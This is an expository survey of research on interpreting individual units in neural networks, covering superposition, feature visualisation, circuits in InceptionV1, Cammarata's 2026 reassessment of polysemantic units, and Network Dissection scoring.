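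There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions involve opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) units in a layer of m should end up with two features. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Simulations agreed with the formula. The two accounts predict different effects of widening a layer. Superposition is unnecessary once there is a dimension for every feature, but chance collisions decline only in inverse proportion to the width. With 256 features, the expected number of shared units falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 units.

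The result depends on two simplifications. First, only one feature is active at a time in the training data, so a shared unit never causes an error. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, they would cancel out in the shared unit, and separating them would reduce the error. But unrelated features may well occur together too rarely for this to affect training much. Second, the hidden units can take negative values, so this exact mechanism does not apply to units with a cut-off at zero. Lecomte and colleagues identified noise in the units as another cause of collisions, besides the activity penalty.

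### Networks that each draw one picture

In the models so far, the researchers feed the true factors directly into the network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) instead used networks that each draw a single picture with visible parts and symmetries. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. One hidden unit's responses to all the pixels also form an image, which shows everything the unit does.

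Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures generated by small networks. Visitors picked their favourites from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by changing the weights of the networks that made them and sometimes adding units and connections. Visitors had no set target, but they arrived at recognisable pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues converted the networks for these three pictures into ordinary layered networks that compute the same thing. They then randomised the weights and used gradient descent to train each network to reproduce its picture. The resulting pictures looked virtually identical to the originals.

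The networks differed greatly inside. The evolved skull network contained only 24 distinct unit patterns. Left-right symmetry appeared in its early layers, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had many more patterns, most of them irregular, and its layers showed no symmetry until the output.

The team also ran weight sweeps, varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. Sweeps in the trained networks mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry, and a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The published figures show favourable examples for both kinds of network, but the team released all the sweeps.

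Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, as when different units draw the two halves of a symmetric skull. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which represents each regularity once and keeps independent parts separate. "Factored" means roughly the same as "disentangled", but "unified" adds a requirement. A network could have a clean unit for each factor and still not be unified, because it computes the same factor separately in several places.

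A rotation could in principle hide a tidy code in the trained skull network. To check, the team redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most, and found only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time, which should have similar effects in both networks if the trained one were a rotated copy of the evolved one. The changes were still meaningful in the evolved network but produced meaningless distortions in the trained one. This is good evidence against a simple rotation, though it covers only a few pictures. Trained networks that used only ReLU units were also disordered.

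It is less clear that gradient descent is the cause. A single picture of a skull does not show that the mouth can open independently of the eyes, so training a network on it does not favor separating the two. The evolved network's history did include such information, because visitors had chosen among many altered pictures. Symmetry appeared in its ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm a finished Picbreeder picture as its target. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

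Picbreeder's design may also have helped. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a reconstruction of the site in which vision-language models replace the visitors. It notes that Picbreeder's starting networks had connections from brightness to hue and saturation, which encouraged colours to follow the shapes. Some of the evolved networks' order was therefore built in from the start. The reconstruction aimed to reproduce the original site's conditions, not necessarily the quality of its representations, so it was not designed to test whether human choices made the units tidy.

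### Making gradient descent find tidier units

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether the right architecture would be enough. When they kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network and retrained the other weights, some units became symmetric. They then tried to find suitable wiring without copying an evolved network, by training a dense network, comparing how units in the same layer respond, removing one of any two that are nearly the same, and retraining the rest. After several rounds, one network had shrunk from 5,477 weights to 343, and its units looked more regular.

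Each network's score is the fraction of its weights that can be changed, one at a time, with a vision-language model still judging that the picture shows, say, a skull. With the same number of weights, networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures, while those pruned by removing similar units scored 0.05 or higher, depending on the optimiser. The score therefore depended more on which connections remained than on how many. But it measures tolerance to small changes, so a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes. It does not test whether each unit tracks one factor.

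The score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer. Do and colleagues argue that a network needs enough layers to combine the parts of a picture step by step, but that extra layers increase the number of untidy solutions that fit equally well. In the random hierarchy model, networks deeper than the hierarchy still learned efficiently. The two results are compatible because a network can learn a task from few examples without having tidy units.

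Kumar and colleagues had speculated that a network trained on many skulls might represent their common structure only once. Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures of different objects and found that the clean units disappeared. Those objects have much less in common than many skulls do, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the architecture alone and changed the training objective. Two of the team, Lehman and Stanley, had also worked on the Picbreeder comparison. They added an autoencoder as a second network. For the butterfly, it compresses one hidden unit's responses to all 65,536 pixels into just two numbers and tries to reconstruct the responses from these. The main network minimises

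L = L_task + λL_aux,

where L_task measures errors in the picture, L_aux is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training therefore favours units whose response patterns are easy to compress. The team rescales every unit's responses to the same mean and variance, so the main network cannot reduce the penalty just by making them smaller.

The autoencoder also learns during training, but only from the responses it already reconstructs best. In the butterfly experiment, these were a quarter of the pixels for each unit. If it learned from all the responses, it might adapt to the irregular patterns and stop penalising them. A second version of the method compresses a whole layer's activity for one pixel at a time.

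In the best butterfly networks, more units had symmetric patterns, and many showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random seed, and both highlighted networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The network trained with the first version also had many redundant units. Redundancy makes patterns easy to compress, but a unified representation would express each regularity only once, so the butterfly results are better evidence that the units are regular than that each unit represents one factor.

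For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks on this task often fit the training problems early but solve the others only much later, and quite suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. All runs used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and is known to speed up grokking.

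| Addition to weight decay | Steps to generalise | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 1 |
| Autoencoder on each unit's responses | 48,000 | 2.0 |
| Autoencoder on each layer's activity | 31,000 | 3.2 |
| Fixed random autoencoder on each layer's activity | 41,000 | 2.4 |
| Autoencoder on each attention weight's values | 8,000 | 12.25 |

The roughly twelvefold gain came from compressing attention weights, which determine how much one position in the sequence draws on another. Compressing the units' responses gave a much smaller gain. For whole-layer activity, an untrained random autoencoder produced much of the speed-up, so part of the benefit may come just from forcing activity into few dimensions. The figures count only the main network's training steps, not the autoencoder's computation. Without weight decay, the attention version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000,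 but two of its eight runs failed to generalise within four million steps.

Faster generalisation suggests that the penalty helped the network find a general rule, but the experiment did not measure whether individual units represented individual factors. The version that compresses each unit's responses needs a fixed place for every possible input, so it is impractical for large domains such as natural language.

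### How much carries over to large networks

Elhage and colleagues were very unsure which of their results apply to real networks. They expected superposition and the split between clean and mixed units to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry and the course of training. Their main evidence was that the toy models matched observations of polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes, so this match alone does not establish superposition. In the autumn of 2026, some researchers argued that the field had misdiagnosed superposition in image networks.

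The toy models predict that sparse features, those that rarely occur, will share units heavily, while common, important features will have clean units. Many properties of text are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with only a modest public presence, whose names probably make up far less than a millionth of the text. The prediction fits the clean curve detectors in the early layers of image networks and the apparent scarcity of clean neurons in language models, though the two kinds of network differ in many other ways.

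Kumar and colleagues' evidence for fractured representations in large models is partly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed each time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They took this as a sign that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that correct answers don't prove that the representation is unified, since the trained skull network's output was also nearly perfect. That is true, but it means that behaviour can't refute their hypothesis, even though it can support it. They also cite several studies of networks' internal workings, which are more informative. These found collections of narrow rules where one general procedure would do, in arithmetic and in the board game Othello. Kumar and colleagues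 acknowledge that more data or the architecture of large models might reduce the problem.

Polysemanticity is harder to measure in a language model than in a toy model. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that existing measures overlook whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money seems to represent two concepts, but it may only be detecting the word. This confusion cannot arise in the toy models, because the researchers wrote the list of features.

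## Pictures of what single units respond to

Nobody has a list of the true factors behind a large collection of photographs. To learn what a unit in an image network does, researchers therefore usually start by either collecting the photographs that activate it most or computing a new image that activates it even more. Both methods are called feature visualisation.

### Two ways to picture a unit

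To collect photographs that activate a unit, a researcher runs a large set of them through the network, records the unit's output at every position, and displays the patches with the highest values. Because the patches are real, they show how the unit behaves on the kind of input the network was built for. But they don't show what causes the response. If the top patches all show dogs on grass, the unit could be responding to the dogs, the grass, or a texture that both share. The patches also show only the unit's highest outputs, where a unit that mixes several features can appear to respond to just one, as some did in the toy models.

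The other method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. Starting from random noise, a program computes how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise the unit's output, and moves every pixel slightly in the helpful direction. It repeats this several hundred times. Each step replaces the image x with

x + η∇a(x),

where a(x) is the unit's output, ∇a(x) lists its sensitivity to each pixel value, and η sets the size of the step. For an active unit in the first layer, the sensitivities are simply the unit's weights, so the image turns into a picture of the weights. In higher layers the sensitivities change as the image changes, and the result can depend on the starting noise.

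Without further constraints, the result usually looks like noise too. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose these range from 0 to 1 and the unit's average sensitivity to them is 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the unit's output then raises that output by about 15, although a person would hardly notice the difference in the image.

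Regularisers steer the program away from such solutions. Some subtract a penalty, so that the program maximises a(x) − λR(x) instead of a(x). R(x) might be the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises fine speckle more than smooth shapes, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step. This favours shapes such as an eye or a wheel, which still excite the unit after a small shift, over speckle that works only at one exact alignment. The program can also adjust the coarse and fine wave patterns that make up the image, scaled so that the fine ones do not dominate. The strictest constraint allows only images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate.

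Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, noted that strengthening these constraints gives a more natural image but makes it harder to tell which parts of the image reflect the unit and which reflect the constraint. They still saw an advantage over photographs, because optimisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from what only occurs alongside that cause. For units that respond to several kinds of input, they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them.

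### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the nine image patches that activated each unit most strongly. Next to each patch, they projected the unit's response back onto the pixels to highlight the parts of the patch that caused it. In their classifier, units in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, and units in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had units that responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units that responded to whole objects in varying poses. These pictures did much to establish the idea that networks learn a compositional hierarchy during training.

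Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a large autoencoder without labels on ten million frames from YouTube videos. They then used labelled pictures to search its many units for the one that best separated cats from other pictures. The optimised image for this now-famous unit resembled a cat's face. The unit was a real but weak cat detector, classifying about 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with about 65% for always answering "no cat".

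In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied a network that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. They asked paid workers to look at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, name what the patches had in common, and mark any that did not fit. Many units in the last convolutional layer responded to one kind of object, such as beds or lamps, although the training labels named only scenes. Scenes are made of objects, so a network that builds wholes from parts can use object detectors to classify scenes.

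None of these pictures shows that single units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activity. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared units with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For unit i, they found the images x with the largest values of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the layer's activity and eᵢ picks out the unit. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v. The top images for random directions seemed to share a property just as clearly as those for single units. They concluded that the information about meaning lies in the space of activity as a whole rather than in individual units.

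They judged this by eye, and random directions pass that test easily in a classifier because its later layers place images of the same class close together. The images farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from a few similar classes. A set of white flowers looks meaningful even if the direction was chosen at random. Later tests against labelled concepts did find single units more interpretable than random combinations of them. Still, a coherent set of top images is evidence that a unit is special only if random directions in the same layer produce less coherent sets.

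### The circuits in *Zoom In*

In *Zoom In*, Olah and his co-authors tried to explain units by their connections as well as by pictures of what they respond to. If people can understand the units in two successive layers, they should also be able to understand the weights between them. The team called a group of units and the weights that connect them a "circuit".

The researchers' best-supported example is a family of units in layer 3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Images optimised to activate these units show curves, and the photographs that activate them most strongly contain curves. The units also respond to artificial drawings of curves, so they are not detecting something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. When the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's response fell as the next unit's rose. The weights from the layer below are positive for short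 curves that follow the path of the curve a unit detects, and negative for curves that bend the opposite way. The researchers also set all the weights by hand to match this explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones. Few claims about single units have this much support, and most of it comes from sources other than feature visualisation.

However, the family of curve detectors has gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes additional curve detectors, found in the early layers with a sparse autoencoder, that fill some of these gaps. The autoencoder also split some polysemantic units into parts that were easier to interpret. So even in the most interpretable part of InceptionV1, some curve features appear to correspond to a direction in activation space rather than to a single unit.

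In later layers, the team found two mirrored pathways that detect dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and further up the two merge into units that respond to heads facing either way. The network's representation is thus disentangled for a few layers, where it separates the direction of the head from the other factors, and then becomes invariant to direction.

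Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs rather than to a single feature. It became the standard example of a polysemantic unit, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses it to introduce the idea. Olah and colleagues called such units a major challenge for their programme and hoped it might be possible to "unfold" a network into pure features.

A unit in layer 4c that detects cars from windows above wheels seemed to show how other units come to respond to unrelated things. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car unit feeds several units whose pictures mostly show dogs. Olah and his co-authors interpreted this as superposition. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same spot, so the network could store the car feature across the dog units and recover it later, leaving more units free for other features.

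Suppose, for example, that ten dog units each receive the car signal multiplied by 0.32. A unit in a later layer adds up their outputs, each again multiplied by 0.32. When a car is present at full strength, the later unit outputs 10 × 0.32 × 0.32, or about 1. If a dog excites just one of the ten units at full strength, the later unit outputs only 0.32, which a small negative constant can cancel. The explanation therefore requires one or more later units with this pattern of weights, because otherwise storing the car feature this way would serve no purpose in the network.

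### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

A picture can look meaningful without helping people predict how a unit will behave. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could make such predictions. Participants saw images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. For InceptionV1, they chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

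Both kinds of picture carry information, and the simpler kind carries more. But a high score on this task is not evidence that a unit tracks a single factor. Someone who sees cat faces and car fronts among the images that most strongly activate unit 4e:55 can pick out a new car front without knowing why the unit responds to both. The new photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, where units look most selective.

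The main argument for optimised images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asked people which version would excite the unit more. People who had seen optimised images were right about two thirds of the time, compared with 60% for people who had seen no images of what the unit responds to. Photographs helped about as much as optimised images, so the expected advantage did not appear.

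*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from participants for nine networks that differed in design, size and amount of training data. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, and some of the newer ones were harder. A later version of the task replaces the participants with a computed measure of how similar two images look, so it can cover far more units. By this measure, networks that classify better tend to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appears within a single network as training proceeds. A layer's position and width also affect how interpretable its units are.

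Optimised images can even be entirely misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a hidden detector D to a network, which outputs 1 for the kind of image that optimisation produces and 0 for photographs. In outline, the unit under study then outputs

max(0, A − kD) + max(0, B − k(1 − D)),

where A is its normal response, B is the response of an unrelated unit, and k is a large constant. For photographs, D is 0 and the second term vanishes, so the unit outputs A. For optimised images, D is 1 and the first term vanishes, so the unit outputs B. The network classifies photographs as before, but the optimised image for the unit shows what excites B.

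Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so this result matters most where someone wants to hide what a network does. The team's check of a normal InceptionV1 is more relevant to everyday use. In much of the network, optimised images excited very different units than photographs of the same class did. An optimised image may therefore excite a unit through a path in the network that photographs seldom activate. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the image that excites a unit most gives little information about the unit's response to other images, unless the unit computes a very simple function. A function that is linear in the pixels would be simple enough, but units in deep layers are usually far from linear.

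### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped find the car circuit, withdrew the original interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic units in InceptionV1. He said the network's architecture made its later layers messy, and weak visualisation tools made them look worse. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presented the text as an informal research essay and a working hypothesis.

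The best-known part concerns unit 4e:55. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay, Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It responds to the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Earlier pictures misled researchers because the optimiser took shortcuts. ImageNet contains so many photographs of cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images, and people thought these were what the unit detected.

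According to Leiphone, Cammarata changed the method in two ways. He tuned the regularisers so that the optimised image excites the network along the same path as real photographs, which addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found. He also looked at what suppresses a unit. InceptionV1's cut-off keeps negative totals from reaching the next layer, so the suppressing images do not show a second feature that the unit passes on. They still narrow down the possible explanations, because a detector of cats and cars would not be expected to respond less to round things.

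The V-shape account fits the cat faces and car fronts well, but it fits the cat legs less obviously. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that could test the account without optimised images, by splitting a polysemantic unit according to the circuits that feed it. The method takes the photographs that excite the unit most, finds which lower units contributed most to each response, and groups photographs with similar contributions. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, cats and cars should excite it largely through the same lower units, whereas if it responds to cats and cars separately, their photographs should form two groups.

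Cammarata gives a simpler explanation of the car circuit. He writes that no later unit draws on the supposed combination of dog units, so the network had not stored the car there for later use. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. Leiphone reports that Cammarata traced the circuit, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" units respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. In his account, the units pass this information to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

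This is a strong objection to the original example, because the superposition account requires a unit that recovers the car. But it removes only one piece of evidence and does not rule out superposition elsewhere. For instance, the curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in the early layers do not depend on the car circuit. Leiphone mentions Cammarata's counterclaim that the features such autoencoders extract respond several times more broadly than the original units.

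### Retraining the network

For the essay's largest result, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and network size the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable units in the original network's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of that layer's units easily interpretable in the new version. He calls the new version the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands.

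The earlier *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes some unclear units in the first layer and suggests that they arose because the training signal probably did not reach the early layers well. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and Adam, which make deep networks much easier to train. Cammarata applies the same kind of explanation to the other end of the network.

Size and data stayed the same, so the comparison is good evidence that a shortage of units did not make the original last layer hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence that the new units are the network's natural building blocks. Calling a unit "easily interpretable" is a judgement. As in Szegedy's experiment, random directions may also look fairly meaningful, because images of the same class lie closest together in a classifier's last layer. The count of interpretable units would be far more informative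 alongside the same count for random directions in that layer.

When readers asked Cammarata whether his methods would work for other architectures, he replied that better-performing models are easier to interpret, according to Leiphone. But Zimmermann and his colleagues found no such improvement across nine networks in their experiments on human participants. Both can be right if Cammarata's particular changes help while most other differences between old and new networks do not. The participants also had only a handful of pictures and a few seconds for each unit, whereas Cammarata could study a unit at length with better tools. Running the prediction task on the retrained network would show how much of the gap comes from the network and how much from the person studying it.

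### What happens when units are scarce

Superposition and Cammarata's account predict different things about small networks. Under superposition, a network stores unrelated features together when it runs out of units, so its units should become less coherent as it shrinks. Cammarata trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Units in the smaller networks covered coarser concepts. For example, one unit might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate units for specific kinds.

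According to Leiphone, he also cut layer 3b from 480 units to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Nothing bypasses this layer, so all information had to pass through the ten units. All ten were still interpretable, but each responded to more kinds of patterns. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered a wide range of round shapes.

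These results are evidence against the idea that units in every crowded layer respond to arbitrary mixtures of features, but they are weaker evidence against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it. In their toy models, a network that lacked room for common features left some of them out and merged correlated features into a single direction for their sum. Curves are common, and curves at nearby angles often excite the same detectors, so a unit for curves in general is roughly what those models predict. Rare features that seldom occur together are a better test, because the toy models predict that such features will share units. Specific kinds of car are rarer than curves, so the results across network sizes are more informative than those from the ten-unit layer.

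As networks grow, concepts split into finer ones, forming an emergent category hierarchy whose levels appear across networks of different sizes rather than across layers. This makes it harder to determine whether a concept has its own unit. A small network may have a single unit for "car", while a larger one may represent the concept only as a pattern over units for particular kinds of car, each of which is easy to interpret. A researcher with a fixed list of concepts could then conclude that the larger network represents cars in a more distributed way, when it has learned finer distinctions.

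### Recursive generalisation

Some units still respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of these as the result of what he calls recursive generalisation. In his account, a unit starts with one pattern and expands during training to related patterns, which can lead to others in turn. He followed a language model neuron that first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

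Leiphone gives the example of a unit that first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and animals among flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but rapeseed and broccoli look like an arbitrary pair. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed the least readable units he could find, and saw that they too had spread to related things.

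Under the recursive generalisation hypothesis, the combination of features that share a unit reflects the order in which the unit learned them, which a researcher can trace using copies of the network saved at different stages of training. This differs from superposition, where features can share a unit simply because they rarely interfere, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the combination. It also differs from the chance collisions that Lecomte and colleagues studied, which depend only on the starting weights.

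This explanation can fit too easily, because a chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two concepts, particularly if someone looks for it after seeing both ends. Saved training stages reduce this risk, because the steps must appear in the right order. A stricter test would show observers a unit at an early stage and ask them to predict which of a few candidate offshoots it will acquire. If growth is orderly, their predictions should be much more accurate than chance.

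Even if the hypothesis is correct, a unit that has grown in this way does not strictly track a single factor. "Do it yourself" and "iy" can vary independently, and a later unit that receives only this neuron's output cannot distinguish between them. Leiphone notes that by "clean" Cammarata means that the network's internal organisation is coherent and that people can read it directly, not that each neuron does only one thing.

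### How other researchers responded

The essay drew unusual attention for a text about image units. Landymore reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised it, and that an OpenAI researcher had called it a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI had its own interest in the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

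Specialists were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several of their views, which MIT Technology Review gathered that October. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much.

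These objections mostly concern the scope of the findings and do not refute the new interpretations of 4e:55 and the car circuit. A catalogue of what every unit responds to would still not explain how thousands of units work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepted part of this criticism, telling MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

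Much of the later argument has been about language models, in which Cammarata also reported mostly readable neurons. In November, his colleagues published a technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply published that month, disputed how few neurons these models need at a time. Neither settles the claims about image networks, but Cammarata has put his retrained InceptionV1 online, where other researchers can browse its units and check his readings.

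## Tests against labelled concepts

Szegedy and his co-authors compared single units with random directions by eye and saw no difference. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored every unit in a layer against a long list of concepts that people had marked in photographs, then scored random directions in the same layer the same way.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

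The Broden dataset combines five labelled image collections and covers 1,197 concepts. Most are objects, scenes and parts of objects, and the rest are textures, materials and colours. People outlined the pixels that show each object or part, whereas scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

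To score a unit k, the team ran every image through the trained network and recorded the unit's output at every position. They set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. They then enlarged the unit's coarse map of outputs to the size of the image and kept the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form a mask, Mₖ, which marks where the unit is most active. For a concept c with labelled pixels L_c, the score is

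IoU = |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / |Mₖ ∪ L_c|.

The score is the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled area, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the images. A perfect match scores 1. A unit counts as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. The result for a layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the total.

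The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers as many pixels as the mask, only about 8% of the mask has to overlap the concept. A random mask would overlap it by about 0.5%, so a unit that passes does far better than chance, but over nine tenths of its mask can show something else. The score also puts large concepts at a disadvantage. The mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers more than about an eighth of them cannot reach 0.04 even if it contains the whole mask. Bau and colleagues reported that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

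### Rotating the layer

The main experiment used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, which the team had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They multiplied the outputs of the layer's 256 units by a random rotation matrix, so each new axis mixed all 256 units, and scored the new axes as if they were units. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it less.

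Because the next layer can undo the rotation, the original and rotated networks classify scenes equally well. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of a similar AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from new starting weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. The upper layers therefore gained almost nothing from having units that match labelled concepts, and a network's accuracy can't be used to judge how well its units match them. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

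These results refute the idea that almost any direction in the layer is as meaningful as a unit. They also suggest why random directions had seemed so meaningful to Szegedy's team. In some cases, such as heads, the top images for a random direction looked highly consistent, but across the whole collection the direction matched the concept less well than a single unit did.

Bau and colleagues considered the result consistent with a stronger idea, that training converges on a special set of axes in which each factor has its own unit. The experiment only partly supports this, because the team compared the units with randomly chosen axes and did not search for a rotation that might produce more detectors than the original units.

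Other studies have found, without using labels, that unit axes are special. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes in image networks that differed in architecture and training objective. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small classifiers while pushing the units of one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. Classifiers pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. Unit axes may therefore matter more in deeper layers, although pushing a network away from a working solution could make it less accurate for reasons unrelated to what its units mean.

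*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives evidence that activity clusters around the unit axes because of the nonlinear function. With functions that singled out other directions, the activity clustered around those instead.

### What raises or lowers the count

People also named the units in AlexNet's five convolutional layers, based on the image patches that activated each unit most. Other raters then judged these names alongside the labels from Network Dissection. The table gives the results for the scene classifier. Its middle columns leave out a few named units that responded to materials.

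| Layer | Units that people could name | Colours and textures | Objects, parts and scenes | Dissection labels rated as fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

Depth changes what units detect more than it changes how many of them people can name. People could name 59% of the units in the first layer, 49% in the second and 76% in the last. Over the same layers, the share of named units that detect colours or textures falls from nearly all to less than a fifth, as expected in a compositional hierarchy. Network Dissection makes the rise in nameable units look steeper than it is, because Broden has few labels for what early units detect. In the first layer, raters accepted 82% of the names people wrote but only 37% of Broden's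 labels.

The case that deeper networks have more concept units is weaker. Zhou and colleagues counted detectors in the last convolutional layer and found the most in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order follows depth only loosely, since the 16-layer VGG ranked above the deeper GoogLeNet. The networks also differ in how many units that layer has, and VGG had the most distinct concepts per unit. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, which Zimmermann's participants found at least as easy to interpret as any newer network. GoogLeNet's low rank is compatible with that finding, because a wider layer can cover more concepts without having clearer units on average.

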